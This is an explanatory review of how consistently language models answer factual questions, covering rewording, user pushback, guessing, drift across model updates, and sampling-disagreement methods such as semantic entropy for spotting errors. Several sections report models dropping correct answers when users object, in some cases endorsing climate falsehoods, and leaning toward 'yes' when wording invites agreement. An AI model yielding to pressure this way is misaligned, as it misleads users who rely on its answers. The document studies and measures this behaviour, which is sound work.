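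In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or opposites, or by adding phrases that invite agreement with varying strength. Many models answered "yes" more often when the wording invited agreement. They were particularly inconsistent when a word was replaced with its opposite. A model that answers "yes" to "Is Ben Nevis higher than Snowdon?" should answer "no" when "lower" replaces "higher", but a model that tends to say "yes" will contradict itself. Some of these tendencies were present before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so learning to please users during that training can't be the whole explanation.

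A description of who seems to be asking can also act as a hint. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They made each request 100 times, each with a description of a different invented American, including age, sex, education and occupation. They then measured how similar the replies' embeddings were. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. Replies were most alike on the leaders of the G7 countries and least alike on the job market.

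This does not show that the models contradicted themselves, because two users could receive different sets of five true facts about the job market. The researchers did not check whether the facts were true. Every request also came with a new persona, so the scores include the ordinary variation between runs, which *Ask Again* found to be large when a request calls for a list. To isolate the persona's effect, a tester would send the same persona several times and check whether replies to different personas differ more than replies to the same one.

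Models can also change a correct answer when a user challenges it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short follow-up nine times, with no new information. On mathematics questions, "You are wrong" reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.0% to 29.1% at its lowest point, and "Are you sure?" reduced it from 41.4% to 36.4%. When they repeated 500 of the questions without a follow-up, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the pushback rather than the length of the conversation.

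They describe the process with two probabilities: *a*, the chance that a follow-up turns a right answer into a wrong one, and *b*, the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. If both stay constant, accuracy settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*), wherever it started. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 5%, for example, it settles at 33%. This explains why GPT-4.1 nano improved by about two points on a very difficult test where it began at 10%. When nearly all the answers are wrong, random switching between the options will correct some of them.

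He and colleagues conclude that models withstand rewording better than simple follow-ups. In their long-run estimates, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost an average of 12.0 points with the follow-ups and 4.0 with reworded questions. But each reworded question came after one of the same challenges, as in "You are wrong. Think about it this way:", so neither figure measures the effect of neutral rewording. The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data, with a predicted long-run accuracy for "Are you sure?" of 25.8%, far below the model's accuracy in any of the ten turns.

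*UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) describes a newer report by UNESCO and University College London, in which models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way, and that some ended up agreeing with falsehoods, for example by denying that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of climate change.

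About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, and users rarely needed fake evidence to change them. The figure covers only answers that changed, so it does not measure how often models abandon correct answers when a user objects. A model that changed only five answers out of a thousand could produce the same figure.

Users are sometimes correct, so a model should not keep its answer every time a user disagrees. A fair test therefore challenges both right and wrong answers and compares how often the model changes each.

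### Knowledge or a lucky guess?

If a model names the right city on three wordings out of ten, it may have stored the fact but not recalled it reliably, or it may have guessed. Finding a better wording can recover a stored fact, but not one that the model never learned.

Faghih and colleagues take the first view because they consider a lucky free-text answer very unlikely. SLAQ makes a similar assumption when it treats getting a fact right in only one format as a failure of recall.

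A model that doesn't know an answer can still do better than picking a name at random. For a Scottish painter, Edinburgh is a sensible guess. If a guesser has a 10% chance of being right on each of ten independent tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Answers to ten wordings are not fully independent, because a model may make the same guess each time. If it always did, the chance would be only 10%. This guesser could therefore have an at-least-once rate anywhere between 10% and 65%, so a high rate is weak evidence of knowledge unless the tester knows how good the guesses are.

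In a middle case, the model works out a likely answer from a clue. Hagström and colleagues found nine types of fact in which more than a fifth of the answers overlapped with the question, as with the Nokia N9, made by Nokia. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) looks for such shortcuts among facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, had completed correctly. About 510 of the answers probably came from shortcuts and about 478 from recall of the exact fact. Some answers in either group may have been random guesses. To identify these, the researchers needed several wordings of each fact to estimate the model's confidence, but the data had only one.

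Several kinds of evidence would help to separate recall from guessing:

- **Invented subjects.** Ask the same questions about Scottish painters who never existed. If the model says "Edinburgh" for 30% of them, then three correct answers out of ten for Anne Redpath are no better than its usual guess.
- **The wrong answers.** If Edinburgh comes up three times and seven other cities once each, the model favours the right answer. If London also comes up three times, it doesn't.
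- **Fresh attempts.** Repeat the wordings that worked, with random sampling on, and add new ones in the same style. A wording that helps recall should keep working, while a lucky guess should not.
- **How well known the fact is.** A correct answer about a very obscure subject is less likely to come from memory.

Whether a model has stored the facts it fails to recall seems to depend on the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning cut the recall failures of the leading models by more than half. Reasoning can't create a memory of an arbitrary fact, so this supports the view that these models had already stored much of the knowledge. Some of the gain may still come from better guesses, since a model can reason from "Scottish painter" to Edinburgh. By contrast, Qwen3 32B stayed at about 4% on SimpleQA with reasoning, which suggests it had little knowledge to recover. GPT-4.1's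 near-equal gains and losses on the same questions fit either explanation.

Training and testing favour models that guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

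A model that guesses more will probably also give less stable answers, because a guess tends to be only slightly more probable than the alternatives. None of the studies above tests this inference. Guesses can also be stable, as when BERT-large named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger every time. A direct test would ask a model questions it never answers correctly, each in several wordings, and count how often its wrong answers to the same question differ. Repeating the test with a stated penalty for wrong answers would show whether less guessing leads to fewer contradictions.

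## Tracking answers over weeks and model updates

Drift is a lasting change in how a service answers, beyond the ordinary variation between runs made close together. To demonstrate it, a tester has to rule out chance and then identify which part of the service changed.

### What can change between two dates

A chatbot's answers can change even if its model does not. The newsletter article *Version Drift* separates changes to the model from changes to its configuration, such as its standing instructions, and to the systems around it, such as a search index. The main possibilities are these:

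| What changes | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a product name | The company replaces it with a newer one | Launch announcements, but not always the day the change reached a given user |
| Hidden instructions | The company tells the chatbot to give shorter answers | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| Routing between models | The service sends some questions to a smaller model at busy times | Usually nothing, though some products name the model that replied |
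| Servers and software | The provider moves the model to new chips | Nothing in a chatbot; a new system fingerprint in some developer services |
| Search results | A newspaper corrects an article | The links that the chatbot cites, but not everything it read |
| The fact itself | A government raises a benefit | The new fact, in official sources |

A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the company places before each conversation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) list three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest that a provider might switch to a lighter model at peak times or choose a model to suit the question, but they don't show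 that any provider does so.

Testers can schedule runs before and after announced changes. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, lists new models and features by date, such as GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. A week without an entry is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because a provider does not have to announce every adjustment.

### Full Fact's ten-week test

Full Fact published the first results of its daily test of chatbots in October 2026. The 22 questions ranged from simple factual ones to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

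The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found clear inconsistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

How serious this is depends on whether a case means a single answer or a combination of model and question. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. If each model answered all 22 questions once a day for 70 days, there were 7,700 answers, and a handful of bad ones would be negligible. But there were only 110 combinations, and a handful of those would be several per cent. Either way, 22 questions about British public life can't give a general rate for factual answers.

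Full Fact also published its questions and benchmark answers. This lets others check the marking, but chatbots that search the web can now find the answers. If the charity reuses the questions in later reports, the chatbots' scores may rise even if their answers to other questions are no better.

The report's title, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes a pattern that an unchanged model would also show. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, independently each day. The chance that it is wrong one day and right the next is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Seventy days contain 69 pairs of consecutive days, so on average the model will go from wrong to right about 11 times, and from right to wrong about 11 times. It also has a 36% chance of being wrong at least three days in a row during that time.

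A single switch or a short run of errors is therefore weak evidence of drift. A tester can still detect drift by pooling daily answers, for example by comparing the share of correct answers in the five weeks before an update with the share in the five weeks after.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known claim of drift in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, they asked 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four because the June snapshot typically answered just "No". Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

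Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They ran their own test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, which ruled out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even when a model listed the right divisors to try, it usually answered without doing the divisions.

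Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model acquires its capabilities in an expensive first stage of training that lasts months. Companies then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper training, called fine-tuning. On this view, GPT-4's default guess had changed, but the study offered no evidence that the model had lost an ability.

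A later version of the study by Chen and colleagues included composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reply well. The March figure fits less well, because 84% is too high for a model that only guessed "prime". The study's composite numbers may have been easier than those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had excluded numbers with small factors.

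The difference between a change in behaviour and a change in capability matters less to someone who relies on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two can affect users in very similar ways, since a prompt that worked in March may stop working in June.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary fact-finding, in which software built on GPT-4 searched Wikipedia to answer questions that combine several facts. Exact matches rose from 1.2% of answers in March to 37.8% in June, but much of the gain may have come from formatting. When asked about the political parties of two people, the March version found the correct answer but did not write it in the format the software required, so the software returned an error. Someone looking only at the scores could have mistaken this for missing knowledge.

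On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Therefore, at most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, although 27.9% of its answers changed.

Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which researchers can measure by running each version twice. The researchers did this in another test, an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the questions between March and June, while 2.8% of answers differed between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the 27%. The same comparison works for factual questions.

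The study compared two versions that OpenAI offered at the same time under different dates. It did not test whether a single dated snapshot stays the same, but later researchers have.

### Does a dated snapshot stay the same?

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, asked a snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, at a temperature of 1. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.632. They found no significant trend over the three months (p = 0.303, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least this large about 30% of the time).

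They did report a daily and weekly rhythm, which they say accounts for 20% of the variation between the averages, and they suggest that busy servers could be the cause. Their own figures give two reasons to doubt this rhythm. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent scores should have one of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The actual figure was 0.083, which leaves only about 2% of the variance for any real change over time. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Six passed the test, compared with about four expected by chance.

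Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes on a much larger scale, monitoring 189 endpoints (the addresses where a provider makes a particular model available to other software). Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they averaged them over 24 readings, compared each average with the next, and flagged only differences far above the endpoint's usual fluctuation.

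They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the GPT-4o snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff tested over the same months. This supports their finding of no lasting drift, but it is weak evidence about a daily rhythm because each average covered a whole day. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models that anyone can download but that many people use through a hosting company. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

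This method can detect changes as small as one step of extra training, but it doesn't show whether any factual answer has changed. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. A tester could therefore use this method for routine checks and run a full set of factual questions only when it detects a change.

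*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a related method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which the model's most likely first tokens are almost equally probable, because the replies to these prompts are the most sensitive to small changes. For the same reason, a factual question that a model answers in two ways about equally often is useful for detecting small changes but is a poor measure of how much the service has changed overall.

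Product updates are a more likely source of drift than changes within a snapshot. For *Changing Tunes*, researchers put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers shifted little overall, and the shifts often coincided with new versions.

### How to test for drift

1. Ask each question several times on every date, in fresh conversations and at the same hours. If the product searches the web, spread the runs over a few days, because runs made within minutes may all depend on the same search results.
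2. Include a control panel of facts that cannot change, such as where Anne Redpath died. Choose some that the product gets right only part of the time, since a small change may not show on questions that it always answers correctly.
3. On the same dates, select a snapshot by its dated name through a developer service and put the questions to it as well. This pinned snapshot lacks the product's hidden instructions and possibly its search tool, so compare how much each one changes rather than their scores.
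4. Save every reply and mark all the dates together, with the dates hidden. If a model acts as judge, it can drift too. Marking March's replies in March and June's in June could then produce a change in the scores without any change in the answers.

The pattern of changes helps to identify the cause:

| Current facts in the product | Fixed facts in the product | Pinned snapshot | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
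| Answers change | No change | No change | The facts or the search results changed |
| Answers change | Answers change | No change | The company changed the product's model, instructions or routing |
| Answers change | Answers change | Answers change | The marking changed, or the provider changed something that affects both |

The tester also has to check that the change is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a product answers a question correctly in 16 of 20 runs before an update and 9 of 20 after it. Fisher's exact test calculates how often the 25 correct answers would split at least this unevenly by chance, in either direction, if the update made no difference. The result is 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. With 15 correct answers before the update instead of 16, the result would be 10.5%.

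This test can miss real drift. If the true chance of a correct answer fell from 80% to 45%, the test would detect the drop only about half the time with 20 runs per date, but more than 90% of the time with 50. Testers usually can't collect more "before" runs once a product has changed, so a large first set is worthwhile.

Testing many questions separately also produces false alarms. With 22 unchanged questions and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68% (1 − 0.95²²). The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of questions, which gives 0.23%. At that threshold, a fall from 16 to 9 would not count as drift, but a fall from 16 to 5 would.

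Alternatively, the tester can run one test on the whole set. Chauvin and colleagues did this with the algebra questions, averaging the absolute change in accuracy on each question so that gains and losses could not cancel out. To judge whether chance could explain such an average, a tester can randomly shuffle each question's replies between the two dates, recalculate the average, and repeat this thousands of times. If only 1% of the shuffles give an average at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

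### Snapshots and retirement dates

Providers eventually withdraw their snapshots. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. It lists each model as active, deprecated (still available, but with a retirement announced) or shut down. Recent notice periods, calculated from the dates that the two companies give, include:

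| Model name | Notice given | Access ends | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-mini-latest (OpenAI) | 17 November 2025 | 16 January 2026 | 60 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 (Anthropic) | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 (Anthropic) | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

OpenAI sometimes gives longer notice. A 2026 email from the company, reproduced in a forum post titled *Deprecation notice*, gave three to six months for a set of older models. But in a 70-day test like Full Fact's, a tester could lose a pinned snapshot before the end even if the provider had announced no retirement at the start. Using two snapshots with different release dates reduces this risk.

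The exact model name matters. According to Anthropic, claude-opus-4-5 is the same model as the dated version in the table. OpenAI's undated names can be less clear. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked which model gpt-5-mini would point to after the snapshot dated 7 August 2025 shut down. A tester who uses the dated name will get an error when the snapshot is removed, which is better than unknowingly getting answers from a different model. A name ending in "latest" is a poor choice for a control, even though OpenAI's *Deprecations* calls chatgpt-4o-latest a snapshot.

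These dates apply to developers and may not match changes in ChatGPT itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported that OpenAI had set no date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it announced the end of API access to chatgpt-4o-latest. Someone testing ChatGPT therefore can't use the developer schedule to tell when the model changed.

In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models limits research, and it has committed to preserving their weights (the numbers that make up a model). This helps outside testers only if they can still run the models. A downloaded model is a more durable control because no company can withdraw it, but it can't replace an earlier version of a commercial model.

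The notice period is the best time to compare an old snapshot with its replacement, because a tester can ask both the same questions on the same days. The facts and the marking will not have changed, so any difference beyond ordinary variation must come from the models or their settings.

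## Using disagreement between answers as a warning

Most of the scores described so far need a list of correct answers, which someone asking a real question doesn't have. That person can still ask several times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers have built several methods on this idea. They work well when a model guesses differently each time but fail when it repeats the same mistake.

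### Why disagreement points to error

If ten answers to a question with one correct answer split six, three and one, at least four of them are wrong. The most common answer is also less likely to be correct when the answers disagree. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain why with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model probably gives "footballer" a high probability, because its training text mentioned Messi often. After "John Smith is a", many words are about equally likely, and the one the software draws will often be false. Asking the same question repeatedly reveals this spread even when a service doesn't show its token probabilities.

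Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word "confabulations" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D. Disagreement between answers can reveal only confabulations, which they distinguish from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception.

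### From counting votes to semantic entropy

The simplest measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. If ten answers split six, three and one, that share is 60%. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model reason step by step, sampled 40 replies to each question and took the most common final answer. They used this method, which they called self-consistency, mainly to raise accuracy, but they also noticed that the share rose and fell with accuracy on school mathematics problems. It can therefore serve as a measure of confidence.

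Voting over whole replies doesn't work for longer texts, because no two will match. SelfCheckGPT therefore scores one sentence at a time. The model writes a passage at a temperature of 0, then 20 more replies to the same request at a temperature of 1. For each sentence in the passage, a language model judges whether each of the 20 replies supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so 14 "no" and 6 "yes" judgements give 0.7. Four other versions replace the judge with a different comparison, such as a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions.

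Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method identified the false sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. The version with a judge can flag a true but minor detail as an invention, because the judge should answer "no" when a reply leaves that detail out.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in the journal *Nature*. It has three steps:

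1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question.
3. Find the probability *p* of each group, multiply each *p* by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign: −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The original method calculates *p* from token probabilities. For services that don't reveal these, Farquhar and colleagues instead use the share of answers in each group, which worked about as well in their tests.

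Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened and answers 1912 six times, 1913 three times and 1911 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with the same meaning would give zero, and ten different years would give the maximum of 2.30.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model may phrase the same year in several ways. The table compares it with grouping by exact text.

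| Ten answers | Entropy by exact text | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 six times, 1913 three times, 1911 once, with one phrasing for each year | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same years, but with the 1912 answers in three phrasings (three, two and one) | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 1912 every time, in three phrasings (five, three and two) | 1.03 | 0 |

Comparing answers by exact text makes the model that always answers 1912, but in varied wording, look less certain than the model in the top row, which gives three different years.

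The software can group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping software by hand and found it correct for 92.7% of trivia answers. When the answers are years, names or numbers, a tester can avoid much of this trouble by deciding how precise an answer has to be and converting every reply to that form.

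Farquhar and colleagues also adapted semantic entropy to longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. This avoids SelfCheckGPT's problem with facts that other replies leave out, because every new answer addresses the claim.

### How to judge the signal

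A warning signal should give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right answer, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

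For example, suppose a model gets two questions wrong, with entropies of 0.90 and 0, and three right, with entropies of 0.33, 0 and 0. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.90 has higher entropy than all three right answers, which gives three points. The wrong answer at 0 ties with two right answers, for half a point each, and has lower entropy than the third, for no points. The total is four points out of six, an AUROC of 0.67.

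In tests by Farquhar and colleagues across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and 0.698 for P(True). P(True) prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the score. All the models tested date from 2023.

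Counting the different meanings in a set of short answers predicts errors nearly as well as semantic entropy does. Kuhn and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten answers contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was larger on questions about a supplied passage, where the count scored 0.66 and semantic entropy scored 0.77.

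Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, compared the most common answer's vote share with the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, which takes every answer into account. For three GPT-4.1 models on hard science and mathematics questions, the AUROC was 0.770 for the vote share and 0.769 for the chance of a match. Someone testing short factual answers can reasonably start with the vote share and try semantic entropy if the vote share isn't good enough.

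AUROC measures only ranking. If every vote share were ten points too high, the AUROC would be the same, but a user who took an 80% share to mean an 80% chance of being right would be misled. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. Semantic entropy is not a percentage, so it has no direct calibration. A tester has to use marked questions to measure how accurate the answers are at each level of entropy.

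In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answers a model repeats more often are more likely to be right. They asked OpenAI models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. In every model, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, the best calibrated model, frequency and accuracy roughly matched, so an answer it gave 70 times in 100 was right about 70% of the time. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage instead, the models consistently overstated it.

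This is the most direct evidence that frequency indicates accuracy in factual recall, but it comes from 2024 models. The researchers also grouped answers by exact text, so "Edinburgh" and "Edinburgh, Scotland" would count as different answers. This makes the frequencies too low and could hide some overconfidence, so o1-preview might have looked less well calibrated if they had grouped answers by meaning.

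A more practical measure is accuracy on the questions that remain after removing the doubtful ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly but gets 14 of the 20 questions with the highest entropy wrong. Removing those 20 leaves 64 right answers out of 80, which raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. The best method can depend on how many questions the user is willing to discard. On the GPT-4 biographies, the remaining claims were more accurate with semantic entropy than with P(True) until about 20% of claims had been removed, after which P(True) was slightly better.

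Small comparisons can't settle which method is best. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reports that, on unambiguous questions from Google users, how often the model repeated an answer and the probability of the answer worked fairly well, and better than asking the model to check itself. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions and found that the correlation with correct answers was 0.31 for the vote share, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

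### When the model repeats the same mistake

None of these methods can use disagreement to detect an error if all the answers agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They asked models each trivia or science question once at a temperature of zero and 15 more times at 0.5. They counted an error as unanimous if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. They then tested several detection methods separately on unanimous errors and on errors where the answers varied, using the same number of each. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

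| Method | Errors that vary | Unanimous errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activity | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The researchers trained both classifiers on one question set and tested them on the other. Of the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best on varied errors and the worst on unanimous ones. The poor result on unanimous errors was almost inevitable, because they have the lowest possible entropy and correct answers can't have lower entropy.

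A method's overall score therefore depends on what share of the model's errors are unanimous. A method with an AUROC of 0.90 on varied errors and 0.45 on unanimous ones would score 0.79 if a quarter of the errors were unanimous and 0.68 if half were. A method with a good published score on one model may not do as well on another that makes more of its mistakes consistently.

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors in which the answers varied between samples, but as many unanimous errors, or slightly more. Unanimous errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. Some of them may look unanimous only because a temperature of 0.5 suppresses less likely answers. An alternative with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 15 samples 46% of the time.

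In multiple-choice tests by Pinhanez and colleagues at a temperature of 1, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on about 16% of general-knowledge questions. Its overall error rate was 19.5%, so most of its errors were repeated, and disagreement between answers would have caught few of them. Errors may vary more on free-text questions, which allow many more wrong answers than the three in a multiple-choice question.

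Ding examined strong agreement on harder questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and ran GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. The results below show how often at least 80% of the answers agreed, and how often the most common answer was wrong, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, among those | Wrong, among all questions |
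|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% | 48–49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1, strong agreement was only a weak sign of accuracy. Answers with strong agreement were wrong 48% of the time, compared with about 65% for the rest. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1 mini, especially when the model reasoned first. Ding saw a similar pattern in a smaller test of Claude models, where 36% of Opus 4.7's answers with strong agreement were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet 4.6's. That test had only 48 questions, so the difference between the two models is uncertain. Ding also suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong listed answer, which would inflate the error rates.

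Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same GPT-4.1 data, and their results show that even answers in complete agreement can be wrong. When all 50 answers to a GPQA question matched, GPT-4.1 was wrong 41% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 26% of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure for GPT-4.1 mini was 17%.

These rates will probably be lower on questions that are easy for a model. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) has the opposite problem. It describes an "agreement paradox", in which strong agreement is a sign of shared error, based on 181 questions chosen because models had already failed them. When answers to such questions agree, they will almost always be wrong, so the result doesn't show that agreement is a bad sign in general.

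### A unanimous answer can change with the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also compared two runs of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 mini on each of 178 GPQA questions. The most common answer differed between the runs for 40% of the questions. For 70 questions, at least 49 of the 50 answers in one particular run matched, but the other run still had a different most common answer for 17% of these questions (95% confidence interval 9% to 26%).

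Random sampling can't explain this. A model that gives one answer 85% of the time has only a 0.3% chance of giving it at least 49 times out of 50, so the true rate behind such a run is probably higher. At a rate of 85% or more, the most common answer would almost always be the same in another 50 tries under the same conditions. But the paired runs generally came from different people with their own prompts, and nobody recorded the model snapshot or the sampling settings. The 17% therefore suggests that a nearly unanimous answer to one prompt may change when the prompt does. It doesn't measure how often an identical test would change its result.

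In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues investigated why wrong answers agree so strongly. For each question, they used other runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer, simulated independent votes with those frequencies, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. If wrong answers agree only because the model tends to give one particular wrong answer to each question, the simulated and real agreement should match.

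They did match for five open models, which answered every question 32 times in each of four runs with one fixed prompt. For GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers can't tell whether the rest comes from the models or the different prompts. For the open models at least, taking more samples with the same prompt would only measure the most common wrong answer more precisely.

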